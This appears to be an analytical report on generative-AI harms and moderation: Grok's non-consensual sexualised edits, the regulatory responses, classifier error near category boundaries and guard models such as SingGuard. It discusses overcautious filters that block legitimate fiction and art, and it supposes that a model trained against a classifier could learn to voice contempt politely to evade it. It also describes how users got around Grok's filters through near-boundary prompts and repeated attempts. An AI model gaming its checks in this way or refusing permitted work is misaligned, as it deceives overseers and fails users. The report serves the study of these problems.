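The person harmed and the person using the tool can also be different people. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava et al., 2026) records the two separately in a taxonomy of AI harms built from about 575,000 Reddit posts. It includes some harms that other lists tend to overlook, such as grief when a company discontinues an AI companion. No output causes that grief, so a classifier has nothing to flag. The data is better for discovering kinds of harm than for measuring how common they are, because Reddit's users are disproportionately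 young, male and American, and about 30% of the posts in a check of 50 that the paper's filter had accepted weren't about AI harm.

The reader may also be another model, since developers train models on text that other models wrote. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that training data can pass safety screening and still make a small research model misaligned, meaning it behaves in harmful ways its developers didn't want.

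### When the host made the content

Removing a post is a sensible remedy when a user made it and the platform only hosts it. Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* argues that this no longer holds when a platform builds a generator into its own service, as X did with Grok, which made sexualised images of real people at users' request.

Platform regulation has traditionally separated capabilities from content. Platforms supply capabilities, such as hosting, search and recommendations, and users supply the content, so moderators remove the content and punish the users. When a platform has a built-in image generator, its own capability is the immediate cause of the image. Moderators can delete each image and suspend each user, but this doesn't make the generator less likely to produce a similar image for the next user who makes a similar request.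 Just Security concludes that regulators should address the capability as well as the content.

An obvious reply is that the user still chooses to request a nude image of a particular woman, and most users never do. The user also usually knows who she is and whether she agreed, which the company may have no way to find out. If a man asks for such an image of his colleague, it would be strange to blame only the product.

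That is a good reason to hold the user responsible, but it doesn't excuse the company, because both can be causes of the same image. If the company suspends the man, other users can still make such images with the same tool. If it blocks the request, he has to find another tool or learn to edit pictures himself, and some people in his position won't bother. So when a harmful request is simple and common, changing the generator will probably prevent more harm than punishing users one by one.

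The other reply is that general capabilities have legitimate uses. A fashion retailer may want to change the clothes in a photograph, and a medical illustrator has to draw naked bodies. Just Security argues that dual use is a poor defence when the harm is severe and foreseeable and proportionate controls could reduce it. It compares image generators to consumer products containing explosives, which the law doesn't permit just because explosives have legitimate uses.

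Just Security's analogy is too simple. A company can leave the explosive out of a toy, but a model that can draw both naked bodies and recognisable faces can probably combine them, and removing either ability would also prevent a lot of harmless work. Just Security's condition that controls be proportionate is more useful. A company can keep the general ability and refuse to sexualise photographs of real people, though this will sometimes mean refusing a harmless edit. Whether those mistaken refusals are acceptable depends on the request. Almost nobody has a legitimate need for sexual images of children, whereas many people have good reasons to edit a photograph of an adult.

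A chat may have no published item to remove. *Speed-Running Content Moderation* argues that developers should instead ask what the model should say, and put most of their effort into training, leaving output filters to catch only rare failures. These filters act late because most companies show a reply while the check is still running, so the user may have read part of a harmful answer before it disappears.

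Removing individual items still matters after a company fixes its generator, because existing pictures keep circulating. It also matters for images made elsewhere. If someone runs a model on their own computer and uploads the result to X, X is only the host, and changing Grok would not affect the picture.

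## What happens at the edge of a category

A generator that refuses to sexualise photographs of real people needs a line between sexualised pictures and ordinary ones. Platforms have long drawn such lines by removing whatever a classifier scores above a threshold. Classifiers make most of their mistakes close to the line, but this does limited damage with human-made content because most holiday photographs and most pornography are far from it.

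Boundary exploitation is the deliberate production of content that falls just on the permitted side of a rule, and generators make it much easier. Someone who wants a slightly more revealing photograph than the last one can type another sentence instead of finding a willing model or spending an evening with an image editor. This doesn't require fooling anyone, since the classifier may correctly label the picture as not nude. People also disguise clearly forbidden content to get it past classifiers, but that is a separate problem.

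### More items near the line, and more attempts

Suppose a classifier is right about 60% of items near the line and 95% of all the others. If 10% of items lie near the line, its error rate is

0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.085, or 8.5%

Now suppose users generate so many borderline items that half of everything lies near the line:

0.50 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.225, or 22.5%

The classifier is as good as before but makes more than two and a half times as many mistakes. It would have 95% accuracy both times on a benchmark of clear-cut cases. Moving the threshold doesn't help much, because it mostly trades missed harmful items for blocked harmless ones.

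Cheap variation also allows repeated attempts. If a filter stops 98% of attempts to make a forbidden picture, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in fifty is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

To bring that chance down to 5%, the filter would have to stop about 99.9% of attempts. The provider could instead allow only five attempts, which would leave about a 10% chance that at least one succeeds. One success is enough for a man who wants a fake picture of a particular colleague. Real attempts aren't independent, however. A filter that rejects one prompt will probably reject a near copy, which lowers the chance of success, but users can also learn from a refusal what to change.

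### Grok's edited photographs

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on X, where users can ask it to alter pictures. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women and children in real photographs, and it posted the results publicly. According to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared Grok's picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from then, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

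Many of these edits contained no nudity. Users asked Grok to put women in bikinis, pose them sexually, give them suggestive props or drench them in fluid. A ban on nudity would not cover a bikini, and neither would most of Meta's definitions of "near nude".

One woman posts a beach photograph of herself in a bikini, and a stranger edits another woman's office portrait to put her in the same bikini. The two pictures can show exactly the same amount of skin, so no threshold for nakedness can separate them. Only the second woman has grounds to complain, because someone changed her clothes without asking her.

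The Guardian reported on about 500 posts that a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin had collected and analysed. Nearly three-quarters were requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. Users coached one another on prompts and suggested further changes to Grok's pictures. The calculation for fifty attempts underestimates the risk from such a group, because each user can start from what worked for someone else.

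### How many images there were

Three estimates of the scale used different definitions.

Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images that Grok posted between 1 and 7 January. One model detected women and the other classified images as sexual or not, and people then checked a selection by hand. The researchers concluded that at least 41% of Grok's posts over the nine days were probably sexualised images of women.

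The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH counted 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised and extrapolated that share to all 4.6 million images from the period. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a third analysis, by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, covering 24 hours in early January.

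| Estimate | What counted | Result | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million in 9 days | About 8,300 |
| CCDH | Anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in sexual-looking fluid | About 3 million in 11 days | About 11,400 |
| Oh | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | One day only | About 6,700 |

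The estimates are reasonably close considering how much the definitions differ. With a sample of 20,000, random error changes CCDH's total by only about 30,000 either way, so the definition matters far more. CCDH's definition doesn't mention consent, so Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would count. The total therefore can't show how many people were victims or how many pictures would have broken a rule against nudity.

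The estimate for children is less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to about 23,000, but random error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, describes this as "at least" 23,000 CSAM images, but the figure is a central estimate, not a minimum. Some of the images may also not meet the legal definition of CSAM, because CCDH's definition includes swimwear. Those images could still seriously harm a child whose photograph was used.

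### X's restrictions

On 8 January, X began by limiting Grok's image creation to users who paid for certain features. The number of images fell significantly, even though X hadn't changed the rule about what Grok could draw.

On 14 January, X said it would no longer let anyone prompt Grok's account for "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still made pictures of women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits, so users could get images close to what the new rule banned. The restrictions also didn't cover Grok's separate app and website, where people could keep making sexual images in private.

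IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports that X also promised to stop Grok from "undressing" real people in jurisdictions where this is illegal. Just Security objects that such a block depends on the user's location, not the victim's. Someone abroad can make a picture of a British woman that circulates in Britain within minutes. The block may still protect some people, since an abuser who targets a classmate or colleague usually lives in the same country, but it does little for anyone well known.

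Problems continued after January. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that a *Wired* investigation in June found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters' finding that Grok would still sexualise people when the user said those people had not consented, so Grok didn't have to infer the absence of consent from the picture.

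### Regulators and lawsuits

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. As of 14 October, it was focusing on whether X had met its duties to protect people from illegal content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). It had set aside the part about children's access to pornography after X fixed a fault in its age checks. Ofcom had not issued a provisional finding, but promised another update before the end of the year. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

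The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission says it will examine whether X did this before adding Grok's functions (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle found that X's three annual risk reports never assessed Grok and that one rated the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". The case was still undecided in early December.

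People agree that the central cases of CSAM and NCII are wrong, but Grok's users made a great many images at the edge of both categories. Children appear in less than 1% of the estimated 3 million images in CCDH's count, and the law is much less clear about a picture of an adult edited to show them in a bikini. Vergnolle treats the Grok case as a test of enforcement where illegality is least in doubt, but that is true only of the worst images. Just Security's argument that regulators can act quickly because people already agree that CSAM and NCII are wrong has the same limit.

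The European Union's new ban on "nudification" tools, which took effect on 2 December, may have the same difficulty. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), it covers AI systems sold for making non-consensual sexual content and systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent it. The second group could include a general tool like Grok. But ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act’s Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* describes the banned images as nudes and edits that remove clothing to "reveal intimate parts", so the ban may not cover edits that show someone in a bikini.

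Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in November. The states claim that the company misled consumers about safety and deliberately weakened Grok's safeguards to attract users (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). X replied that offenders had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", which now block requests for "explicit" images of minors or real people. xAI had itself sued one such user in July.

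Circumvention is a poor explanation for most of what happened in January, when people asked Grok in plain words for bikini images and it complied in public. The word "explicit" also doesn't change the status of the leotard images. X wants people who make CSAM prosecuted, and they should be, but Harrison Dupré notes that more than 90% of xAI's reports to NCMEC lacked the information needed to be useful.

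### Blocked fiction and art

Many people have good reasons to work with content near the edge of a prohibited category, so a provider that refused all such requests would block legitimate work. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen et al., USENIX Security 2025) compared the moderation policies of 14 generative AI tools and then examined users' experiences with six of them.

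The policies of the 14 generative tools largely followed those of online platforms, but many prohibited sex and violence, whereas platforms often let adults decide how much of either they want to see. Many rules also applied to all "content", without distinguishing text from images or conversation from creative writing. Only five of the tools clearly explained how to appeal, and most of those appeals concerned suspended accounts rather than blocked requests.

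Gao and colleagues collected 1,123 relevant Reddit posts and analysed a random sample of 130, along with their 3,839 comments. Users of all six tools described filters that stopped pornography, scams or hate speech, and some were grateful. But users of all six also complained that the tools ignored the context of creative work. Filters treated horror and fantasy as violence, and romance and art as sexual content. One user couldn't ask DALL·E for a "headshot", apparently because the word also has a violent meaning. Others said their blocked scenes would have been acceptable on network television or in books for young teenagers.

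These complaints can't show how often filters make mistakes. People are more likely to post about a refusal than about a request that went through, and nobody checked whether their prompts were as harmless as they said. The posts also date from October 2024 or earlier. They are better evidence of how refusals affect people. One user gave up on DALL·E for fear of setting off more warnings, and another waited five months to get an account back.

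The more requests these users make, the more likely they are to be wrongly blocked. If a filter wrongly blocks 5% of harmless scenes, a novelist who needs all twenty of hers has a 64% chance of losing at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰), the same as the abuser's chance of getting the one picture they need in fifty attempts. She is also more likely than the abuser to stop after a warning, because she doesn't want to lose her account over a story.

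### Whether one line can serve both groups

The novelist and the abuser usually ask for different things, though when they ask for the same thing, a single threshold has to disappoint one of them. Someone writing a horror story needs descriptions of wounds but hardly ever needs a photograph of a real stranger in different clothes. A strict rule for edits to photographs of people and a looser one for fiction could have prevented most of January's pictures without affecting the novelist.

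One of the Reddit users in Gao and colleagues' study proposed allowing violence and some nudity as long as the picture isn't photorealistic. That would help painters, but people often disagree about which generated images look real. It is easier to check whether the user supplied a photograph, and that information was always available when Grok edited one.

Some requests would still be difficult. A cartoonist may want to put a politician in a ridiculous swimsuit, and a user may call a sexual story about a named colleague a novel. A woman who wants to change the swimsuit in her own photograph would get a refusal she doesn't deserve. For realistic edits, it seems right to accept that undeserved refusal, because she can use another tool, while nobody can reliably take back a humiliating picture once it is public. The same reasoning would not justify refusing to depict a medieval battle, because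 that refusal protects no one in particular.

### Drift in training

Users exploit a category's boundary on purpose, but training might also push a model towards one unintentionally. Suppose a developer penalises a model during training for every output that a safety classifier flags. The model can avoid the penalty by producing harmless text or harmful text that the classifier misses. If the classifier relies heavily on slurs, the model could learn to express the same contempt politely. Ordinary users would then see this text without having asked for it, and suspending accounts or limiting attempts would not stop it.

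The Grok episode isn't evidence of drift, because users requested the pictures. Gao and colleagues found complaints about bland, relentlessly positive fiction, and they attribute the blandness mainly to training models towards widely accepted opinions. That training moves text away from the edge of the category, so the complaints aren't evidence of drift either.

Two findings about toxicity scores come closer to showing drift. Perspective agrees less with human readers on text from detoxified models, which shows that a score's meaning can change once developers optimise against it. But the disagreement is more likely to come from harmless text being flagged than from hateful text being missed. Wyer and colleagues found that inequality between groups grew in OpenAI's models without a matching trend in toxicity scores. Drift could explain this too, but so could many other changes between models,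 and the study doesn't show that OpenAI trained any of them against the classifier that produced the scores.

Drift is plausible because models often learn to exploit flaws in whatever score they are trained on, but this evidence is indirect for harm categories. A developer could test for drift by training two copies of a model, one with the classifier's penalty and one without, and giving both the same ordinary prompts. People would then label the outputs that the classifier passed. If they found more harmful text from the penalised copy, the training would have moved some of the harm into text the classifier misses.

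## Rewriting the definitions

A developer whose classifier misses harmful text can often retrain the classifier without changing the definition. Just Security similarly argues that regulators can extend existing prohibitions to generated content "without redefining categories", because only the method of producing the harm in Grok's images was new. Regulators did not need persuading that CSAM is harmful or that consent matters for intimate images, and Britain could act under its existing Online Safety Act.

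### Where the old rule is enough

Extending a rule works when the assumption that fails is evidential. If the assumption is constitutive, the rule needs a new reason.

| Content | Assumption that fails | Does extending the old rule work? |
|---|---|---|
| Newly generated terrorist propaganda | Propaganda circulates in copies (evidential) | Yes, with a different detector |
| A hateful slogan that a model writes and a user posts | A person composed the words (evidential) | Yes |
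| A generated intimate image of a real woman | A private occasion took place (evidential) | Yes, but parts of the rule need new wording |
| Generated cruelty to an invented animal | An animal suffered (constitutive) | Only if the platform has another reason, such as sparing viewers |
| Generated abuse of an invented child | A child was abused (constitutive) | Probably not under American CSAM law |

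Intimate images are Just Security's best example, but even there lawmakers had to write a separate offence for forgeries into the TAKE IT DOWN Act, because the offence for authentic images depends on the privacy the person pictured could expect when the image was taken.

Sexual images of invented children are the clearest counterexample. Hardly anyone defends them, but that doesn't help prosecutors if the courts allowed the ban because it protected real children. Other harms, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, fell under no traditional category, so there was no old prohibition to extend.

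### Appearance and likely effect

A simple way to fix a rule about origin is to base it on what the content looks like instead. A moderator can judge whether a video appears to show a burning city without knowing how it was made. But people often disagree about what looks real, and a rule against imagery with no victim needs a new justification.

Appearance tests are also easy to evade. A user who can't get a photorealistic nude of a colleague can ask for a watercolour, and her coworkers will still recognise her. Rules that protect identifiable people should therefore depend on whether viewers would recognise the person, and realism should matter only in rules about deception.

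A rule about an author's intention can be rewritten to depend on the words' likely effect on readers, a test similar to one some legal scholars propose for courts. The new rule can be applied even when nobody meant the words, but somebody has to decide which readers count. A joke about a religion may amuse most of its members and frighten one whose mosque was attacked last week. A platform can at least see who follows an account, while a chatbot's developer may know very little about the one person reading.

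### Ten questions instead of one

Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026), in *xList-Hate*, split the judgement "is this hate speech?" into ten yes-or-no questions, which they drew from definitions by platforms and international organisations:

1. Does the text target someone for a protected characteristic?
2. Is it hostile to them?
3. Does it use a slur?
4. Does it dehumanise them?
5. Does it blame them for society's problems?
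6. Does it call for discrimination or exclusion?
7. Does it threaten them or wish them harm?
8. Does it encourage violence?
9. Does the speaker endorse the message, rather than quote it or joke?
10. Would a reasonable member of the group feel attacked?

A language model answers each question without seeing its other answers, and never has to decide whether the text is hate speech. The ten answers go into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no branches learned from labelled examples. A platform with a different policy can retrain the tree in moments and reuse the same answers.

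Girón and colleagues tested this with eight language models on five datasets of human-made text. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random hateful text above a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The checklist beat a direct question to the same model in 37 of 40 comparisons. With Mistral 24B, for example, AUC on one dataset rose from 0.625 to 0.802. Splitting the question may not explain the whole improvement, because the checklist also had examples in its prompts and a tree trained on labelled data, both of which the direct question lacked.

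The results are more mixed against fine-tuning, which trains the model itself on a labelled dataset. Girón and colleagues emphasise relative AUC, a classifier's score on unfamiliar datasets divided by its score on the dataset it learned from. The checklist did better by this measure in 22 of 24 pairings of model and training set. But a low score on the familiar dataset makes the ratio look good, as it did for Llama 8B when trained on the largest dataset:

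| Method | AUC on familiar data | Average AUC on unfamiliar data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 0.780 | 0.816 | 105% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.911 | 0.887 | 97% |

Fine-tuning produced the better classifier here on both kinds of data. On unfamiliar datasets, the checklist did better in absolute terms in only 8 of the 24 pairings.

The checklist's main advantage is that it rarely fails badly. With six of the eight models, its average AUC on unfamiliar data stayed between 0.84 and 0.90 whichever dataset the tree was trained on, while the fine-tuned versions of those six ranged from 0.66 to 0.91. The checklist did worse with the other two models, Llama 1B and 8B. Classifying each text requires ten model calls, which took 2.7 seconds in total with the largest model on a single graphics card.

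Reviewers can also see which answers decided a case. One post called its opponents "lunatics", and the model classified the word as a slur, which is doubtful because it doesn't refer to a protected group. Girón and colleagues defend the final verdict that the post was hate speech, but anyone who disagrees can see which answer to dispute.

None of the test data came from generative models. Question 9, on endorsement, would be hard to apply to their outputs, because when a chatbot insults a minority unprompted, there may be no speaker who endorses anything. Endorsement was among the five most influential questions in the trees, so a wrong answer could easily change the verdict. Question 10, on likely effect, had little influence, probably because texts that dehumanise or threaten a group nearly always make its members feel attacked. A developer could rewrite question 9 for model outputs and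 leave the other nine alone, which is impossible with a classifier that returns a single hate score.

### Sorting harms by exposure

Some harms aren't visible in the content. *Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024) studies 35 incidents involving AI-generated speech from 2019 to 2023 and sorts the harms by how the affected person was exposed to the speech and what the responsible party intended.

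A person can be the subject of generated speech, interact with it, suffer because of it or be excluded from it, for instance if a generator erases their way of speaking. The responsible party is whoever created or deployed the generator. They may have intended the harm or caused it while pursuing something else, such as profit or entertainment.

Swatting shows why this is useful. In one incident, anonymous callers used synthetic voices to report fake bomb threats, which sent armed police to schools and homes. The police interact with the generated speech and are deceived by it, but they are also responsible for some of the harm because they break down the door. The people inside may be injured without ever hearing the voice. A category defined by faults in the recording would capture little of this harm, because the same words from a real witness would be a public service.

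Some voice actors in the study had signed contracts as early as 2005, long before current voice cloning existed, and companies later relied on those contracts to train and sell synthetic versions of their voices. The actors lose work even if every sentence the synthetic voices read is harmless.

However, a filter rarely has the facts needed to apply this scheme. A speech generator's provider sees a script and a choice of voice, but doesn't know who will receive the call. The scheme also still relies on intention, with all the difficulties that brings. It is therefore better for investigating incidents and choosing safeguards than for labelling recordings. Some of the evidence behind it is thin. In two of the 35 incidents, journalists had cloned their own voices to test security systems, and nobody was harmed. Hutiri and colleagues found no case of anyone creating a speech generator to do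 harm, so that part of their framework is untested.

### What an answer makes possible

Chatbot developers have often trained models to guess a user's intention and refuse if it seems bad. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows that this approach is fragile. OpenAI's o3 model gave full technical details for igniting a pyrotechnic material at a distance when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused a request for the same information that began "Tell me how to".

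Their alternative, which OpenAI used in GPT-5, judges the answer instead. During training, the model earns a reward for each answer:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A severe violation has a safety score of 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A refusal can still earn something if it includes an explanation and a safe alternative. For crime, safety depends on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier, so a model may describe car thieves' methods in general terms but not give instructions.

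The formula doesn't strictly enforce the policy. Suppose a borderline answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.6 for safety, while a fully compliant answer scores 0.5 and 1. The formula gives the borderline answer 0.6 and the compliant one 0.5, so training favours a mild violation. How often this happens depends on how much small breaches lower the safety score.

The fairest test compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers read answers to 2,000 prompts, mostly about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the old version, which was trained to refuse. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%. In automated tests, the new version was safer when the user's purpose was unclear but slightly less safe on openly malicious requests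 about crime.

In the controlled comparison, the new training left safety on 620 prompts related to biological risks about the same and raised helpfulness by roughly half a point on a four-point scale. On the same prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's, but GPT-5 differed from o3 in many ways besides the new training.

Intention still counts if the user states it. The model refuses someone who says he wants to blow up a building, even if he asks for general information that it would give to others. That is reasonable, because a stated plan is much better evidence of intention than the way a request is phrased. Other work, such as *ALTSTEER* (2026), keeps refusal as the boundary and tries to improve what the refusal contains.

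Severity is a good test for answers that help someone do something, but it is less useful when the text or picture is itself the harm. For example, a generated picture of a colleague in a leotard may humiliate her even if it doesn't help anyone do anything else.

### Banning the generator

The European Union's ban on nudification tools goes further. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not sell or deploy AI systems in the EU that generate non-consensual intimate content or CSAM, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The Commission's guidelines for applying it are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027. Just Security had expected existing laws to cover much of this, but the EU wrote a new prohibition, which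 took effect almost a year after Grok's images appeared.

The ban can apply before anyone makes a picture, and it doesn't depend on a victim finding one. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them to deepfake pornography. Manipulated images were live for only eight, all women. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a politician's biography or portrait next to a link to a nudification tool. A rule about images gives no grounds for removing anything from such a page, because the portrait is innocent and the nude may not exist yet. The ban may not cover the page either, because the page only links to a generator. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover gateway sites and the misuse of models that anyone can download.

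A ban on generators still needs a definition of the forbidden image. *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the EU's definition as a realistic image, video or sound clip that exposes the intimate parts of an identifiable person, or depicts them in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The word "realistic" brings back the appearance test, so the watercolour nude may be outside the ban. Consent is also hard for a tool to check. Providers can still sell a system with adequate safeguards. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) lists safe prompt design and abuse detection among these safeguards, but neither can establish whether the woman in an uploaded photograph consented.

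Enforcement has barely started. Mantzarlis reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (2026) that nine of the biggest nudification sites were still online on the day the ban took effect. These sites had over 38 million visits in October, more than six million of them from the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The only leading site that seemed to have gone offline was governed by Estonian law. One day is too short to judge a ban, but sites based outside the EU will be harder to reach. The Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta what they do to stop such tools from spreading through their services, which may be a faster way to cut off users.

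### A taxonomy built from complaints

All of these redesigns start from a harm that somebody had already named. Rowe and colleagues started from what people complained about. They used Google's Gemini model for each step:

1. Filter 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, which left 575,000 about AI harms.
2. Summarise each post and extract short concepts from it, such as "API token leaks", for a total of 1.6 million.
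3. Merge the concepts in batches of 200 until 43,000 remained.
4. Organise the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories, each defined by its mechanism, its impact and its boundary with neighbouring categories.

They didn't give the model an existing taxonomy to follow, although it may well have learned some in training.

Two researchers then checked the result against the MIT AI Risk Repository, an expert list with 24 subdomains. The Reddit taxonomy fully covered 13, partly covered 8 and did not cover 3. The gaps included AI welfare and the concentration of power. Cyberattacks were covered, but weapons development was not. In the other direction, the expert list lacked several harms that users described:

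- pay algorithms that treat gig workers unequally
- training on users' data without their consent
- extra work caused by employers who adopt AI too early
- grief when a company discontinues an AI companion

Rowe and colleagues' method fully covered only 13 of 24 well-documented harms, so their conclusion that it reliably finds all of them is too strong. They found posts on the missing topics, but too few to justify a category. Ranking by frequency puts common annoyances above rare disasters, and the taxonomy has subcategories for service outages and paywalls.

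### A rule on graphic violence, rewritten

Suppose a platform has this rule:

> Remove footage of a violent death or serious injury if the user posted it to celebrate the suffering, or if the victim's family asks. Put a warning screen over footage that a user posted to report or condemn the event.

It makes at least four assumptions about how people make content.

| Words | Assumption | Kind |
|---|---|---|
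| "footage" | A camera recorded the scene | Constitutive for the reporting exception, since invented footage reports nothing |
| "the victim's family" | The victim exists | Constitutive for removal at the family's request, but not for sparing viewers |
| "to celebrate", "to report or condemn" | A user meant something by the post | Evidential, as a clue to how the post treats the victim |
| "posted" | Somebody published an item to an audience | Evidential, since a picture in a private chat can still wrong the person it shows |

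The old rule mixes three reasons for acting, and each assumption matters to only some of them. A rewritten version can give each reason its own clause:

1. To spare viewers, put a warning screen over any realistic image or video of a violent death or serious injury, whether a camera or a model made it. A model should produce one only on request.
2. To protect the person shown, remove the item if that person or their family objects, or if the accompanying words mock them. A model should refuse to make such an image of a real private individual.
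3. To protect the public record, treat an item as reporting only if it records the event. Label generated scenes that could pass for recordings. If nobody can establish the origin, keep the item up and label it "unconfirmed".

Three hard cases show what changes:

| Case | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| An account posts a generated massacre as live news from a real war and condemns it | Warning screen | Warning screen and a label that a model made it |
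| A man uploads a colleague's photograph and asks a chatbot to show him with his throat cut | No clause applies, because nobody was injured and nobody posted anything | Refusal |
| A witness with a new account posts real footage of a shooting, and many users report it as AI-generated | Warning screen | Warning screen and an "unconfirmed" label |

The old rule applies an exception meant for journalism to the fake massacre video. The new rule corrects this only if the platform finds out that a model made the video. If it doesn't, the fake massacre and the real shooting get the same "unconfirmed" label, which is unfair to the witness. Removing all unconfirmed footage would be worse, because it would hide real killings. The platform can't find out where a video came from by rewording its rules.

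The new rule works better for the colleague's picture because it stops the man before he has anything to send. It would also block a joke Halloween card that the colleague had agreed to, but that seems a small loss.

The new rule is harder to apply. If a moderator has to answer three questions about an item, with an independent 90% chance of getting each right, she gets all three right only 73% of the time (0.9³). The platform would also have to relabel its training data, because the old labels don't record whether the person shown is real or whether the event took place.

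## Classifiers that read the written rule

A conventional safety classifier learns its categories during training, so a platform that rewrites a rule has to relabel its examples and train again. A policy-conditioned classifier takes the text of the rule as an input each time it judges an item:

- conventional: f(item) → label
- policy-conditioned: f(rule, item) → label

When a classifier reads the written rule, a platform can change a definition by editing the document. If its rule on gore covers only footage and users start posting generated oil paintings of beheadings, the platform can add "or paintings", and the new wording applies to the next upload. The checklist by Girón and colleagues offered some of this flexibility, but its decision tree still had to learn each platform's policy from labelled examples.

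In practice, a model may read the new rule and go on applying the old one.

### SingGuard, step by step

SingGuard is Ant Group's family of guardrail models for text and images. *SingGuard* defines its task as

f(x, P) → (y, z, c)

The item x consists of a user's request, any attached images, and the AI model's reply if there is one. P is the list of active rules, which can be category names alone or full definitions with exceptions. The output y is the verdict (safe or unsafe), z is an optional written explanation, and c is the title of the broken rule. If no active rule covers a harmful item, the correct verdict is "safe".

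Ordinary training data would teach a model to ignore P, because each item always has the same label. Ant Group's researchers therefore made the label depend on the rules:

1. They gathered text and images from public datasets and generated more, for a final total of about 2.5 million text samples and 600,000 samples with images. Several language models labelled them under a default taxonomy of more than 80 risk types.
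2. They changed the rules around an item and worked out its label again. An unsafe item becomes safe, for example, if the new rule contains an exemption that covers it.
3. They trained the model to give an initial verdict and, in over a million examples, to go through the rules one at a time before giving a final answer.
4. They trained it further by reinforcement learning, mostly on hard cases such as changed rules. The model wrote several answers to each item, and each answer earned 0.8 points for the right verdict and 0.2 for naming the right rule.

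In step 4, the researchers neither rewarded nor penalized the initial verdict, because they worried that the model would otherwise commit to a verdict in its first word and use the explanation to justify it.

The finished model has three modes. The fast mode gives a verdict and a rule title, and the slow mode adds the full explanation. The hybrid mode starts with a verdict and calculates its confidence as

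s = p(verdict) / (p(safe) + p(unsafe))

If s reaches a threshold the operator has chosen, the model stops there. Otherwise it continues with the slow mode. In the confident cases, where the model stops early, a user who appeals would get no explanation or rule title.

### Following a changed rule

The researchers tested SingGuard on 2,000 examples, split into four equal groups by whether the example was harmful under the default taxonomy and whether an active rule covered it. The table shows how often SingGuard's slow mode and Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model, flagged the examples in each group. These rates are calculated from the published accuracies, assuming every error was a wrong verdict.

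| Under the default taxonomy | Does an active rule cover it? | Correct verdict | SingGuard flagged | Qwen3-VL-8B flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Yes | Unsafe | 75.8% | 52.4% |
| Harmful | No | Safe | 27.8% | 26.2% |
| Harmless | Yes | Unsafe | 57.0% | 38.0% |
| Harmless | No | Safe | 8.4% | 5.6% |

Including a relevant rule raised SingGuard's flagging rate by about 48 percentage points for both kinds of item, compared with 26 and 32 points for Qwen3-VL-8B. SingGuard therefore responds much more to the written rule.

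But the default taxonomy still had an effect. Whether or not a rule applied, SingGuard flagged items that were harmful under it about 19 points more often than other items. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the gaps were 14 and 21 points. Some of this difference may arise because an item that breaks an ordinary safety rule may also break a new one more obviously. Still, SingGuard missed 43% of the violations that only a new rule covered and flagged more than a quarter of the items that no longer broke any rule.

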